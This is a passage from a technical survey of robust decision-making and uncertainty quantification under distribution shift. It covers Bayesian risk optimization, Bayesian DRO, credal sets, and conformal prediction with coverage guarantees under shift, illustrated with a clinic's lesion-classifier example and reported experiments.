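Finding the worst case in a generative set means searching over a neural generator, which is not a concave problem. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm therefore generally finds an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the generator no longer raise the loss. Another distribution in the set may have a higher loss, in which case the reported worst-case loss is too low.

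## Combining parameter uncertainty with distributional uncertainty

A worst-case rule ignores how plausible each distribution in its ambiguity set is. A posterior weights distributions by the evidence, but only those that the chosen model can represent. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shapiro, Zhou and Lin, 2023) proves that if the model family doesn't contain the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on the member closest to it in KL divergence. With enough data, a Bayesian can therefore become certain of a wrong answer. Several methods try to avoid both problems by combining an ambiguity set with a posterior.

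Suppose a clinic with a new camera can either rely on its lesion classifier (action A) or send every photograph to a dermatologist (action B). Under the posterior, the classifier has a 90% probability of working with the new camera and a 10% probability of failing. The average loss per patient from A is 1 if the classifier works and 11 if it fails. The loss from B is always 3. If we average over the posterior, the loss from A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2, so we choose A. Under the worst-case rule, we compare 11 with 3 and choose B, and we would do so even if the probability of failure were one in a million.

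### Applying a risk measure to the posterior

Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, look for a middle ground. Their method, Bayesian risk optimization, solves

min over a of ρ[H(a, w)], with w drawn from p(w | D) and H(a, w) = E_{P_w}[cost(a, z)].

Here P_w is the distribution of outcomes z if the parameters are w, and H is the expected cost of action a under that distribution. The risk measure ρ summarizes the possible expected costs in one number. Value-at-risk at 80% is the smallest c for which the expected cost is at most c with posterior probability at least 80%. Conditional value-at-risk at 80% is the mean expected cost over the worst 20% of the posterior. For action A, half of that 20% comes from the failure hypothesis and half from the other hypothesis, so the mean is (11 + 1)/2 = 6.

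| Risk measure | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | A |
| Mean + 0.2 × variance | 3.8 | 3 | B |
| Value-at-risk, 80% | 1 | 3 | A |
| Value-at-risk, 95% | 11 | 3 | B |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 80% | 6 | 3 | B |

Value-at-risk does not depend on how bad the outcomes beyond its level are. At 80%, A would still score 1 if failure cost 1,000. Adding the variance can rank an action below one that is worse under every hypothesis. With a weight of 2 on the variance, A scores 20, so the rule would rank it below an action that always costs 12, even though A costs less under both hypotheses.

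Conditional value-at-risk has neither flaw, and it is also a worst case. At the 80% level, it equals the highest expected cost when each hypothesis can have up to five times its posterior probability. The earlier lesion example applied the same fivefold limit to patients instead of hypotheses. Raising the probability of failure from 10% to 50% gives the same cost of 6.

The extra caution fades as data accumulate. Wu and colleagues show that for a large sample of size n, the 95% value-at-risk exceeds the true expected cost by about 1.64σ/√n on average, where σ depends on how sensitive the cost is to the parameters and how much each observation reveals about them. Quadrupling the data therefore halves this margin. A shrinking margin makes sense if the model family contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, the margin still disappears as the posterior narrows, but the error in the model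 remains.

### A worst case around each hypothesis

Bayesian DRO, which Shapiro and colleagues proposed, adds protection against a wrong model family. It puts a KL ball around the distribution that each parameter setting predicts, finds the worst case in each ball, and averages these worst cases over the posterior:

min over a of E_{w ~ p(w | D)}[sup over Q with KL(Q ‖ P_w) ≤ ε of E_Q[cost(a, z)]].

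For a small radius ε, the inner worst case is approximately the mean cost plus √(2ε) times its standard deviation under w. The formula is exact if the costs are Gaussian.

If A cost exactly 1 or exactly 11, Bayesian DRO would change nothing, because each ball contains only reweightings of outcomes that its hypothesis allows, and the weights on the hypotheses stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose instead that A's cost is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 around either mean. A radius of 0.02 raises the mean by 0.4 under each hypothesis, so A costs 2.4 and remains the better choice. A radius of 0.18 raises it by 1.2, so A costs 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 12.2 = 3.2. B's cost has no spread, so it stays at 3, and B becomes the better choice. For the same reason, no radius protects the clinic if it is wrong about the dermatologist's fixed price.

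Shapiro and colleagues tested the method on the newsvendor problem. The newsvendor pays 3 for each unit ordered, 3 for each unit left over and 8 for each unit of unmet demand. The model assumed exponential demand, which was correct in some experiments, while in others the true distribution was a truncated Gaussian. The table compares Bayesian DRO with the plain Bayesian average, which sets ε to 0. A three-product version of the problem leaves out the ordering cost.

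| Experiment | Observations | Bayesian average: mean cost | Variance | Bayesian DRO: mean cost | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong family | 5 | 35.8 | 1,119 | 36.2 | 824 |
| Wrong family | 20 | 32.2 | 833 | 33.2 | 601 |
| Right family | 5 | 87.0 | 12,410 | 87.6 | 8,743 |
| Right family | 20 | 80.2 | 10,774 | 80.2 | 8,969 |
| Wrong family, three products | 10 | 184.1 | 10,031 | 198.2 | 5,845 |

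In the single-product experiments, Bayesian DRO cut the variance by 17% to 30% and raised the mean cost by at most 3%. With three products, the variance fell by 42%, but the mean cost rose by 8%.

These results depend on how Shapiro and colleagues chose the radius. They used the smallest ball that contains some distribution under which the best order for the observed data is optimal. A more obvious choice is a ball large enough to contain an estimate of the true distribution. With three products, this larger ball raised the mean cost to 254.7, 38% more than the Bayesian average.

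Bayesian DRO had a better trade-off between mean and variance than a Wasserstein ball around the observed demands when the model family was right, but a worse one when it was wrong. In almost all the experiments, Bayesian DRO beat a KL ball around the observed demands, which cannot include demand levels the newsvendor has not yet seen. New demands in all these tests came from the same distribution as the training data, so the tests measure protection against small samples and a wrong family, not against a later shift.

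### One worst case around the posterior

An average of worst cases is not a worst case under any single distribution, because each hypothesis has its own. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, object that a decision-maker who wants worst-case protection cannot read it off such an average. They keep the ordinary DRO objective, with a single worst case over one set, and use the posterior to build that set. They propose two Bayesian ambiguity sets:

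- The predictive set contains every Q with KL(Q ‖ E_w[P_w]) ≤ ε. It is a ball around the posterior predictive.
- The expected-divergence set contains every Q with E_w[KL(Q ‖ P_w)] ≤ ε. Its members must be close to the hypotheses on average.

The predictive set can shift weight between hypotheses, which Bayesian DRO can't do. If A costs exactly 1 or 11, a radius of 0.044 lets the probability of failure rise from 10% to 20%. A's worst-case expected cost is then 3, so B is better at any larger radius.

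The expected-divergence set has a simple form if the model belongs to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian, exponential and gamma distributions. In that case

E_w[KL(Q ‖ P_w)] = KL(Q ‖ P_ŵ) + G,

where P_ŵ is a single member of the family and G ≥ 0 reflects the spread of the posterior. The set is therefore a KL ball of radius ε − G around P_ŵ, and it is empty if ε is below G.

This convenience has a drawback when the hypotheses are far apart. With the two Gaussian hypotheses about A's cost, P_ŵ is a Gaussian with mean 2, which neither hypothesis predicts, and G is 1.125. The expected-divergence set includes the failure hypothesis only if ε is at least 11.25, while the predictive set includes it once ε reaches about 2.3, the logarithm of 10. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that for the same ε, the expected-divergence set lies inside the predictive one.

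Oddly, the radius also grows as the clinic collects more data if ε stays fixed. For a Gaussian with known variance σ², Dellaporta and colleagues had already shown that G is the posterior variance of the mean divided by 2σ². With a weak prior and n observations, this is about 1/(2n). If ε is 0.06, the radius is 0.01 after 10 observations and 0.055 after 100. A developer therefore has to choose ε again as data arrive. The 2025 paper derives the value of ε at which the ball just includes the true distribution, and a developer can estimate this value from the data.

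The predictive set has a different problem. If a Gaussian's mean and variance are both unknown, the posterior predictive is a Student-t distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the dual formula for the worst case is infinite for common cost functions. Dellaporta and colleagues avoid this by replacing the predictive distribution with a finite sample from it, but the result is approximate.

The experiments compared both sets with Bayesian DRO on newsvendor problems, using 20 training observations and 500 simulated datasets. With five products and a correct Gaussian model, both sets gave better combinations of mean cost and variance than Bayesian DRO. With one product and only 25 or 100 samples from the model, Bayesian DRO was worse in some settings. With 900 samples, all three methods performed similarly. Bayesian DRO has to sample parameters and then outcomes for each one, so much of the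 two sets' advantage seems to come from needing fewer samples rather than from a better objective.

The portfolio experiment used 1,363 weeks of returns on 28 stocks from the Dow Jones index. Each of 109 tests fitted a Gaussian model to 52 weeks, chose a portfolio and measured its returns over the next 12 weeks. For a portfolio with weights a, where costs are negative returns, the expected-divergence set has a closed-form worst case:

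m̂ᵀa + √(2(ε − G)) × √(aᵀΣ̂a).

Here m̂ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance of the costs under P_ŵ. The investor minimizes expected cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The expected-divergence set and Bayesian DRO had similar trade-offs between mean and variance, and the predictive set did worse than both. Solving the problem took about 0.01 seconds with the expected-divergence set and 3.4 or 4.5 seconds with Bayesian DRO (the paper gives both figures). Unlike the newsvendor tests, the portfolio tests use later data from a changing market, but they don't show how performance depends on the size of the change.

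### A prior on the data distribution itself

All these methods start from a parametric family. Bariletto and Ho (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics Meets Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead put the prior on the whole data distribution p. The model's weights w are then simply a decision to optimize:

min over w of E_{p ~ posterior}[φ(E_{z ~ p}[loss(w; z)])].

The prior is a Dirichlet process, which requires a guess p₀ at the data distribution and a number α that acts like a count of imaginary observations. If φ is the identity, the objective is the mean loss on the n training examples, weighted by n/(n + α), plus the expected loss under p₀, weighted by α/(n + α). With 100 examples and α = 25, the expected loss under p₀ gets 20% of the weight.

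In linear regression, if p₀ makes the label and all the features independent standard Gaussians, the expected squared error under p₀ is 1 + ‖w‖². Minimizing this average is then ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, with a penalty of α/n.

Caution comes from making φ convex, so that high expected losses count for more. Bariletto and Ho use φ(t) = β exp(t/β) − β. In the clinic's decision, β = 10 makes A equivalent to a certain cost of 2.59, so the clinic still picks A. With β = 5 the equivalent is 3.47, and it picks B. As β grows, the equivalent approaches the average of 2, and as β shrinks to zero, it approaches the worst case of 11. For this φ, under technical conditions, the objective is the same as

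min over w of max over P of {E_{p ~ P}[expected loss under p] − β KL(P ‖ posterior)}.

The worst case can thus move away from the posterior, but pays a penalty for doing so, and there is no sharp boundary.

Bariletto and Ho tried the method on small or noisy problems, such as estimating a mean from 10 good observations and 3 outliers, or fitting a regression with 90 features of which only 5 mattered. They also used real data on diabetes, wine quality and liver disorders. The method did better on average than the standard alternatives, and its results varied less from one training sample to another. They let β grow with n to guarantee convergence to the best decision, so the method's caution again fades as the sample grows. They also assume that all the data come from the same source, so their analysis does not cover the move to a new hospital.

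### What learning removes

Gotoh and colleagues, who found that learning removes sensitivity to the posterior but not to the likelihood, derive this from an objective with two layers of worst case. One layer perturbs the posterior by up to ε, and the other perturbs the predicted distribution under each w by up to δ. If both are small KL radii, the expected cost rises by approximately

√(2ε) × SD_w(E[cost | w]) + √(2δ) × E_w(SD[cost | w]).

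The first term contains the standard deviation of the expected cost across hypotheses, and the second contains the average standard deviation of the cost within a hypothesis. For action A with Gaussian costs, these are 3 and 2. If a trial shows that the classifier works with the new camera, only one hypothesis is left and the first standard deviation falls from 3 to 0. The second stays at 2, because costs still vary from patient to patient and their assumed distribution might be wrong. For action B, both are 0 even before the trial.

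Their example is a seller who sets a price p when expected demand is α₀ + α₁p. The posterior means are 5 for α₀ and −0.5 for α₁, and demand has a known standard deviation of 3. Without robustness, the best price is $5 and the expected revenue is $12.50. If the seller learns that α₀ and α₁ exactly equal those means, posterior sensitivity is zero. Likelihood sensitivity is still 3√2 × p, which is about 21 at a price of $5 and falls as the price falls. With δ = 0.02 in their chi-squared version of the objective, the robust price is about $4.40, which lowers expected revenue by only $0.18.

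Data can still help check a likelihood. The result holds δ fixed, but thousands of observed sales could show that demand is close to Gaussian and so justify a smaller δ, at least for the market the data came from.

### Sets of probabilities as beliefs

Some researchers would replace the single posterior with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs. One way to build a credal set is to start with several priors and apply Bayes' rule to each.

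For example, a clinic could use every prior that amounts to two imaginary lesions, divided in any proportion between malignant and benign. Before any data, the probability of malignancy could be anything from 0% to 100%. After three malignant lesions out of five, it lies between 43% and 71% (3/7 and 5/7). After 300 out of 500, it lies between 59.8% and 60.2%. The width of the interval shows how much the answer still depends on the prior.

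Manchingal and colleagues argue that a single distribution can't fully express ignorance. In their example, someone who assumes a standard pack might give the ace of spades a probability of 1/52, but an unknown deck could have missing or duplicate cards. A posterior over possible decks would also represent this doubt, so the argument is strongest against the single prediction made by averaging over that posterior. But the posterior needs a prior over decks, and with few draws it depends heavily on which prior is chosen.

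They also say that uninformative priors such as Jeffreys' depend on how one writes the parameters. This is true of uniform priors but not of Jeffreys' prior, which was designed to avoid that problem. If a lesion's width is uniform between 0 and 1 centimetre, its squared width has a 50% chance of being below 0.25, whereas a uniform prior on the squared width would give 25%.

A credal set may not settle a decision. If the clinic's probability that the classifier fails is between 5% and 30%, A's expected cost is between 1.5 and 4, while B's is 3. A worst-case rule picks B, and treats the credal set as an ambiguity set over hypotheses. Manchingal and colleagues describe another option, the "pignistic" probability, the set's centre of mass. Here it is 17.5%, so A's expected cost is 2.75 and the clinic picks A. This rule always gives an answer, but it discards the width of the interval, which was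 the reason for using a set.

Manchingal and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, four methods based on credal sets, probability intervals and related ideas detected unfamiliar images better and more consistently than ensembles and approximate Bayesian networks. The four methods also had a better combination of accuracy and calibration. Manchingal and colleagues advocate these methods, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Their results concern classification and detection, and don't test whether credal sets lead to better decisions than a posterior with a risk measure.

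### A Bayesian method for covariate shift

Slavutsky and Blei keep a single posterior but let its prior depend on the test input, and train it on small random resamples that imitate covariate shifts. These resamples serve a similar purpose to an ambiguity set. No one knows which resamples resemble the future data, so the training objective also penalizes differences in performance between them. This is less extreme than optimizing for the worst resample.

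They argue for learning from simulated shifts because distance from the training data can be a misleading guide to how hard an input is. Extreme inputs are unfamiliar but easy for a classifier trained on many inputs near the boundary between two classes, while inputs near the boundary are hard for one trained only on extreme inputs. To test the second case, they removed the middle of the input range from the training data. Their method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018, 0.034 and 0.099 for three distance-based methods, and its accuracy of 90.0% tied with the best of them. In a regression problem where test inputs covered twice the training range, its root-mean-square error was 0.068, compared with 0.081 for the best alternative.

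It also had the highest accuracy in six image experiments, three with corrupted CIFAR-10 images and three with celebrity photographs. But 10% of each training set consisted of the kind of image that made up 90% of the test set, so resampling could produce small datasets dominated by that kind. The comparisons also left out deep ensembles and DRO.

Slavutsky and Blei prove that resamples can approximate unseen shifts, but the proof relies on drawing enough of them that at least one is probably close to the test distribution. To match the frequencies of 10 input bins within a total difference of 0.1, the number of resamples their bound gives as sufficient is more than 10²². The experiments used 10 or 30. Far fewer than the bound may be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't guarantee the good results in the experiments.

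## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees under shift

Conformal prediction works with any trained model and returns a set of labels, such as {melanoma, mole}, instead of a single label. The user chooses an error rate α, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the new case comes from the same distribution as some held-out labelled examples. This guarantee requires neither a prior nor a correct model family. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed the framework in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019).

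### Split conformal prediction

The textbook by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begins with the split version, which takes four steps:

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and keep n other examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example a score that is high when the model's output fits the true label badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label.
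3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold q is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If q is 0.7, the set for a new lesion contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives melanoma 55%, mole 35% and eczema 10%, the set is {melanoma, mole}. In regression, the score is usually the size of the prediction error, and the set is every value within q of the prediction.

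With fewer than nine calibration examples, the threshold's position for a 90% target is larger than the number of examples, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the labels.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Their order therefore gives no information about which one is new. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable.

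We assume that no two scores are equal, so the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the true label exactly when this score is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99, which means that its rank is 90 or lower. This has probability 90/100, so the coverage is 90%. For other values of n, the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

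This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier produces high calibration scores, which raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Coverage alone therefore doesn't make the sets useful. For example, a rule that ignores the photograph and returns every label 90% of the time and no labels otherwise also has 90% coverage.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, but a clinic has only one. With 99 calibration examples, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across such sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports 1,000 trials on ImageNet, each with a new calibration set of 1,000 images. Plain split conformal prediction averaged 90.1% coverage but reached 90% in only 54.7% of the trials.

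To reach the target with probability 1 − β over calibration sets, one can raise the level of the quantile to

1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

For β = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is 93.4%. With this correction, every trial reached 90%, and the average set grew from 1.8 to 2.7 labels.

Coverage is also an average over patients. If 80% of lesions are easy to classify and 20% are hard, sets that cover 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones have an overall coverage of 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 200 calibration examples. Three methods each covered about 90% of cases overall, but 95% to 97% of the easy cases and 73% to 79% of the harder ones. Coverage was lower for the harder cases even though their sets were much larger, with 3.4 to 3.9 of the five labels on average.

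A clinic can calibrate separately for each known group if it has enough examples of each. Coverage for every individual input is a much stronger guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, when inputs vary continuously, any method that provides it for all distributions must produce intervals of infinite expected length.

### How shift reduces coverage

If a new hospital has equal numbers of easy and hard lesions, the coverage in the example falls from 90% to 82.5%. Hard cases are more common there than in the calibration data, so the new scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores.

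The total variation distance TV(P, Q) between an old distribution P and a new one Q limits the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. One such event is that the true label's score is at most q, so for any threshold

Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − TV(P, Q).

Averaged over calibration sets, coverage is at least 1 − α − TV(P, Q). In the example, the total variation distance is 0.3, so the bound guarantees 60% coverage, while the actual coverage is 82.5%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that lets every calibration example have its own distribution. For independent data, this bound allows coverage to fall below 1 − α by up to twice the average distance between the calibration examples' distributions and the test distribution.

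The bound also holds if P and Q are the distributions of the scores instead of the full data, and the score distributions are often much closer together. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution functions. This distance is never larger than the total variation distance.

A visible change in the inputs may therefore do little harm. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* tests a model that predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction. Calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors. But calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on turning ones reduced coverage to 66.9%. Shift can also raise coverage, for instance if the new labels are less noisy.

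### Reweighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, one can correct the threshold with the density ratio from importance weighting, w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x). For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

p_i = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

and the threshold is the smallest t for which the examples with scores up to t have a total weight of at least 1 − α. The remaining weight, which belongs to the new input, counts as an infinite score. Tibshirani and colleagues' proof follows the earlier one. Given the 100 examples in no particular order, the chance that example i is the new one is now p_i instead of 1/100.

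In the two-group example, each easy calibration lesion gets a ratio of 50/80 = 0.625 and each hard one gets 50/20 = 2.5. If the new input carries more than 10% of the total weight, no finite threshold reaches 90%, so the set contains every label. With 99 calibration ratios that average 1, this happens when w(x) is above 11. Including every label is sensible for a kind of lesion that was rare at the old hospital, but, like importance weighting, the method can't handle a kind that the old hospital never photographed.

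Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and an artificial shift in two of the five input variables. Over 5,000 trials, unweighted intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, and weighted intervals covered 90.8%. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials, because unequal weights reduce the effective number of examples to roughly (Σw)²/Σw². By this formula, 80 easy and 20 hard lesions with the ratios above are equivalent to 64 equally weighted ones.

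In practice, the exact ratio is unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no new labels. If the classifier gives x a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Coverage was 91.0%, but with a random forest as the classifier some intervals were much longer. The test was favourable because it had few input variables and no concept shift. The ratio is much harder to estimate for photographs.

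For label shift, the weights are p_new(y)/p_old(y), and the method tries each candidate label y for the new case. This requires the label frequencies in the new data. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage within every label implies coverage under any label shift, so using a separate threshold for each label avoids that requirement. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) similarly guarantees coverage under covariate shift for every reweighting in a class that the user chooses in advance.

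For gradual drift, Barber and colleagues recommend weights fixed in advance, such as 1 for the new case, 0.99 for the latest example, 0.99² for the one before, and so on. The user needs only a rough idea of which data to trust, and coverage stays at the target if no drift occurs. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of plain conformal intervals fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to 90%. But if the weights shrink too quickly, the intervals become useless. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the calibration weights always sum to less than 9, which is under 90% of the total once the new case's weight of 1 is included, so every 90% interval is infinite.

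### Protecting against every distribution in a ball

An ambiguity set requires a limit on the size of the shift, but no knowledge of its direction. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) constructs prediction sets that keep their coverage for every distribution in an f-divergence ball, and estimates from data how large a shift to expect.

For a KL ball of radius r, one can work out the threshold by hand. Suppose that a threshold covers a share b of the old cases. The worst reweighting makes the uncovered cases more common, and can lower coverage to any c that satisfies

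c ln(c/b) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − b)) ≤ r.

To keep coverage under shift (c) at 90% with a radius of 0.021, coverage without shift (b) has to be 95%, so the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. With a radius of 0.144, the threshold has to be the largest score. With any larger radius, 99 examples are too few, and every prediction set contains all the labels.

*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) combines two kinds of change. Every score may move by up to η, and a share ρ of the cases may change arbitrarily. The threshold is

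q = (quantile of the scores at level 1 − α + ρ + (2 + ρ − α)/n) + η.

So ρ raises the level of the quantile and η adds a margin to its value, as *When Environments Shift* (2026) explains. With n = 1,000, α = 0.1, ρ = 0.02 and η = 0.002, the threshold is the 92.2% quantile plus 0.002. If ρ is as large as α, there is no finite threshold.

### What the extra coverage costs

The August 2026 paper *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats both methods as ways of raising the same threshold, which is a quantile of the scores. Conformal prediction raises the quantile's level, while Wasserstein DRO adds a radius to the quantile's value. Raising the level by a small amount e raises the threshold by about e/f, where f is the density of scores near the threshold, so the same increase in level raises the threshold much more when high scores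 are sparse.

The main test of shift used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. In each of 200 trials, the methods were calibrated on 1,000 clean images and tested on corrupted versions of the other 49,000, with a coverage target of 90%. Under Gaussian noise, the coverage of plain split conformal prediction fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest. The shift-aware methods had higher coverage, but all of them got worse as the corruption grew. The table gives the results for the mildest motion blur. "Wasserstein" means that every score may move by up to 0.008, and "Lévy–Prokhorov" uses the values of η and ρ above. Like both DRO methods, the methods marked "stricter" aim to reach 90% coverage for at least 90% of calibration sets.

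| Method | Mean coverage | Trials reaching 90% | Median set size | Trials with all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain split conformal | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, Wasserstein, stricter | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| DRO, Wasserstein | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Conformal, Lévy–Prokhorov | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal, Lévy–Prokhorov, stricter | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
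| DRO, Lévy–Prokhorov | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The method with the highest coverage returned all 1,000 labels in a third of its trials. Its score is 1 minus a probability, so it can't exceed 1, and every label enters the set once the added margin pushes the threshold above 1. The average set size can hide such trials. In a test on clean images, one DRO method's sets averaged 63.1 labels over all trials, but only 3.0 when the 6% of trials that returned every label were excluded.

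The 90.7% coverage is also partly a result of tuning, because the researchers chose η and ρ so that this method would reach 90% at the lowest severity. A clinic without labelled data from the new hospital couldn't tune them this way. At higher severities the same values were too small, and raising them would have enlarged the sets. In tests at the second severity level, set size grew steeply with η and more gently with ρ, so most of the protection should come from ρ when the score has an upper limit.

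For the turning vehicles, the prediction set is a circle around the predicted position, so a larger margin never makes it cover everything. Plain conformal prediction covered 66.9% of cases with a radius of 20.3 metres. The basic Lévy–Prokhorov method covered 90.5% with a radius of 30.2 metres, and the stricter one covered 96.9% with 36.7 metres. A circle that size is wider than most roads, so it may not help much in planning a route. A better model of turning would shrink the circle without reducing coverage, which changing the threshold cannot do.

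### Adjusting the level from past errors

If true labels arrive after each prediction, a method can correct itself without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès, in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), update the error rate used for the next set:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which enlarges later sets, and each success raises it by 0.001.

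Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average error − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The right side shrinks as T grows, because α_t can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α_t is below 0, the method returns every label and can't miss, so α_t rises. When α_t is above 1, the method returns no labels and always misses, so α_t falls. If α_1 is 0.1, the average error after 10,000 cases is at most 10.11%, whatever the shift. After 100 cases, the bound is 21%.

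This guarantee covers only the average over time. After a change of camera, the method could miss several melanomas in a row and still meet the guarantee by producing needlessly large sets later. The guarantee also depends on prompt and complete feedback, but a clinic may learn the true diagnosis only for the lesions it biopsies.

### Unknown mixtures of subpopulations

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the new data mix the same subpopulations as the old data in unknown proportions. A second classifier estimates the probability λ_k that an input comes from subpopulation k. The threshold is the smallest q that satisfies

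Σ_k λ_k m_k(q)/(n_k + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where n_k is the number of calibration examples from subpopulation k and m_k(q) is how many of them have scores up to q. Suppose that a clinic has 99 easy and 99 hard calibration lesions, and that λ is 0.5 for each group. A threshold that admits 98 of the easy scores and 82 of the hard ones gives 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 90%.

One version of the method calculates λ for each photograph, and another averages it over a batch of new photographs. The batch version only needs the second classifier to be right on average in each new environment. Wang and colleagues claim a guarantee for the single-photograph version too, but in their proof they treat each photograph as typical of every subpopulation it might belong to. Photographs that could belong to more than one subpopulation may be unusually hard to classify, and coverage can then fall below the target even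 if the second classifier is perfect.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 100 mixtures of 26 ImageNet subpopulations, with a 95% target. Both kept coverage close to 95%, whereas plain conformal prediction fell short on some mixtures. Calibrating for the hardest subpopulation always reached the target but gave far more coverage than necessary. A third version needs no subpopulation labels and instead weights calibration examples by their similarity to the new input. It reached the target on most mixtures, though it has no proven coverage guarantee. None of the versions is designed for a subpopulation that was absent from the calibration data.

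### Calibrating on new labels

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes methods that assume a known density ratio, label shift or a stated neighbourhood of distributions from methods that use labelled data from the new setting. If a clinic can label 99 randomly chosen lesions at the new hospital, it can calibrate on those alone. The original proof then applies, however much the hospitals differ.

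Guaranteeing coverage for melanoma in particular takes many more labels. A finite threshold for 90% coverage requires at least nine melanomas, and if 2% of lesions are melanomas, the clinic would have to label about 450 lesions to find that many. The threshold would then be the highest of only nine scores, so one unusual melanoma could make all the sets large.

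## How the methods behave when the data shift

A developer who has no labels from the new setting has to choose a method in advance, based on experiments with other data. Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They tested classifiers of photographs, text and online advertising data. They applied 16 types of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images.

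### Temperature scaling and the 2019 comparison

Temperature scaling, one of the methods tested, divides a trained network's logits by a constant T, the temperature. The developer picks the T that gives the best log-likelihood on held-out examples. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing which label it ranks first.

Suppose a lesion classifier always gives its predicted label a logit 4 higher than the other label's. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−4), or 98%. If it classifies 88% of the held-out lesions correctly, the best temperature T is 2, which lowers the confidence to 88%. At a new hospital it classifies only 60% correctly, and matching that would take a T of about 10. But the held-out lesions came from the old hospital, so T stays at 2 and the confidence stays at 88%.

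Temperature scaling gave a low calibration error on clean and mildly distorted images. The error rose considerably as the distortions got stronger, but it was still much lower than without correction. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles of ten networks declined the least, with the highest accuracy under distortion and the best calibration when it was severe. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or heavy distortion, so the ensembles' size doesn't explain their advantage. Five members provided most of the benefit, though ensembles of up to 50 kept improving slightly.

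The methods ranked differently on handwritten digits. Mean-field variational inference had the lowest accuracy on clean digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Most methods also made confident predictions on images from a dataset with no digits.

### Shifts that arise in practice

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a model encounters in deployment. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets from the WILDS benchmark, including animal photographs from new camera locations, satellite images from different years and product reviews by new reviewers. The study measured a signed calibration error, the ECE without the absolute values. This error is negative when a model is mostly overconfident and positive when it is mostly underconfident.

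For convolutional image classifiers, ensembles were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single-basin methods, even though all the members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in their last layers. Using SWAG or dropout within each member helped only slightly more.

Ensembles brought no benefit on the two text datasets. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members, which start close together, all end up in the same basin of the loss. But the image networks also shared a starting point and trained for a similar number of steps, so this explanation is incomplete. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that language model. The most accurate methods on text used variational inference, but they were significantly more overconfident than an ordinary network on the product reviews.

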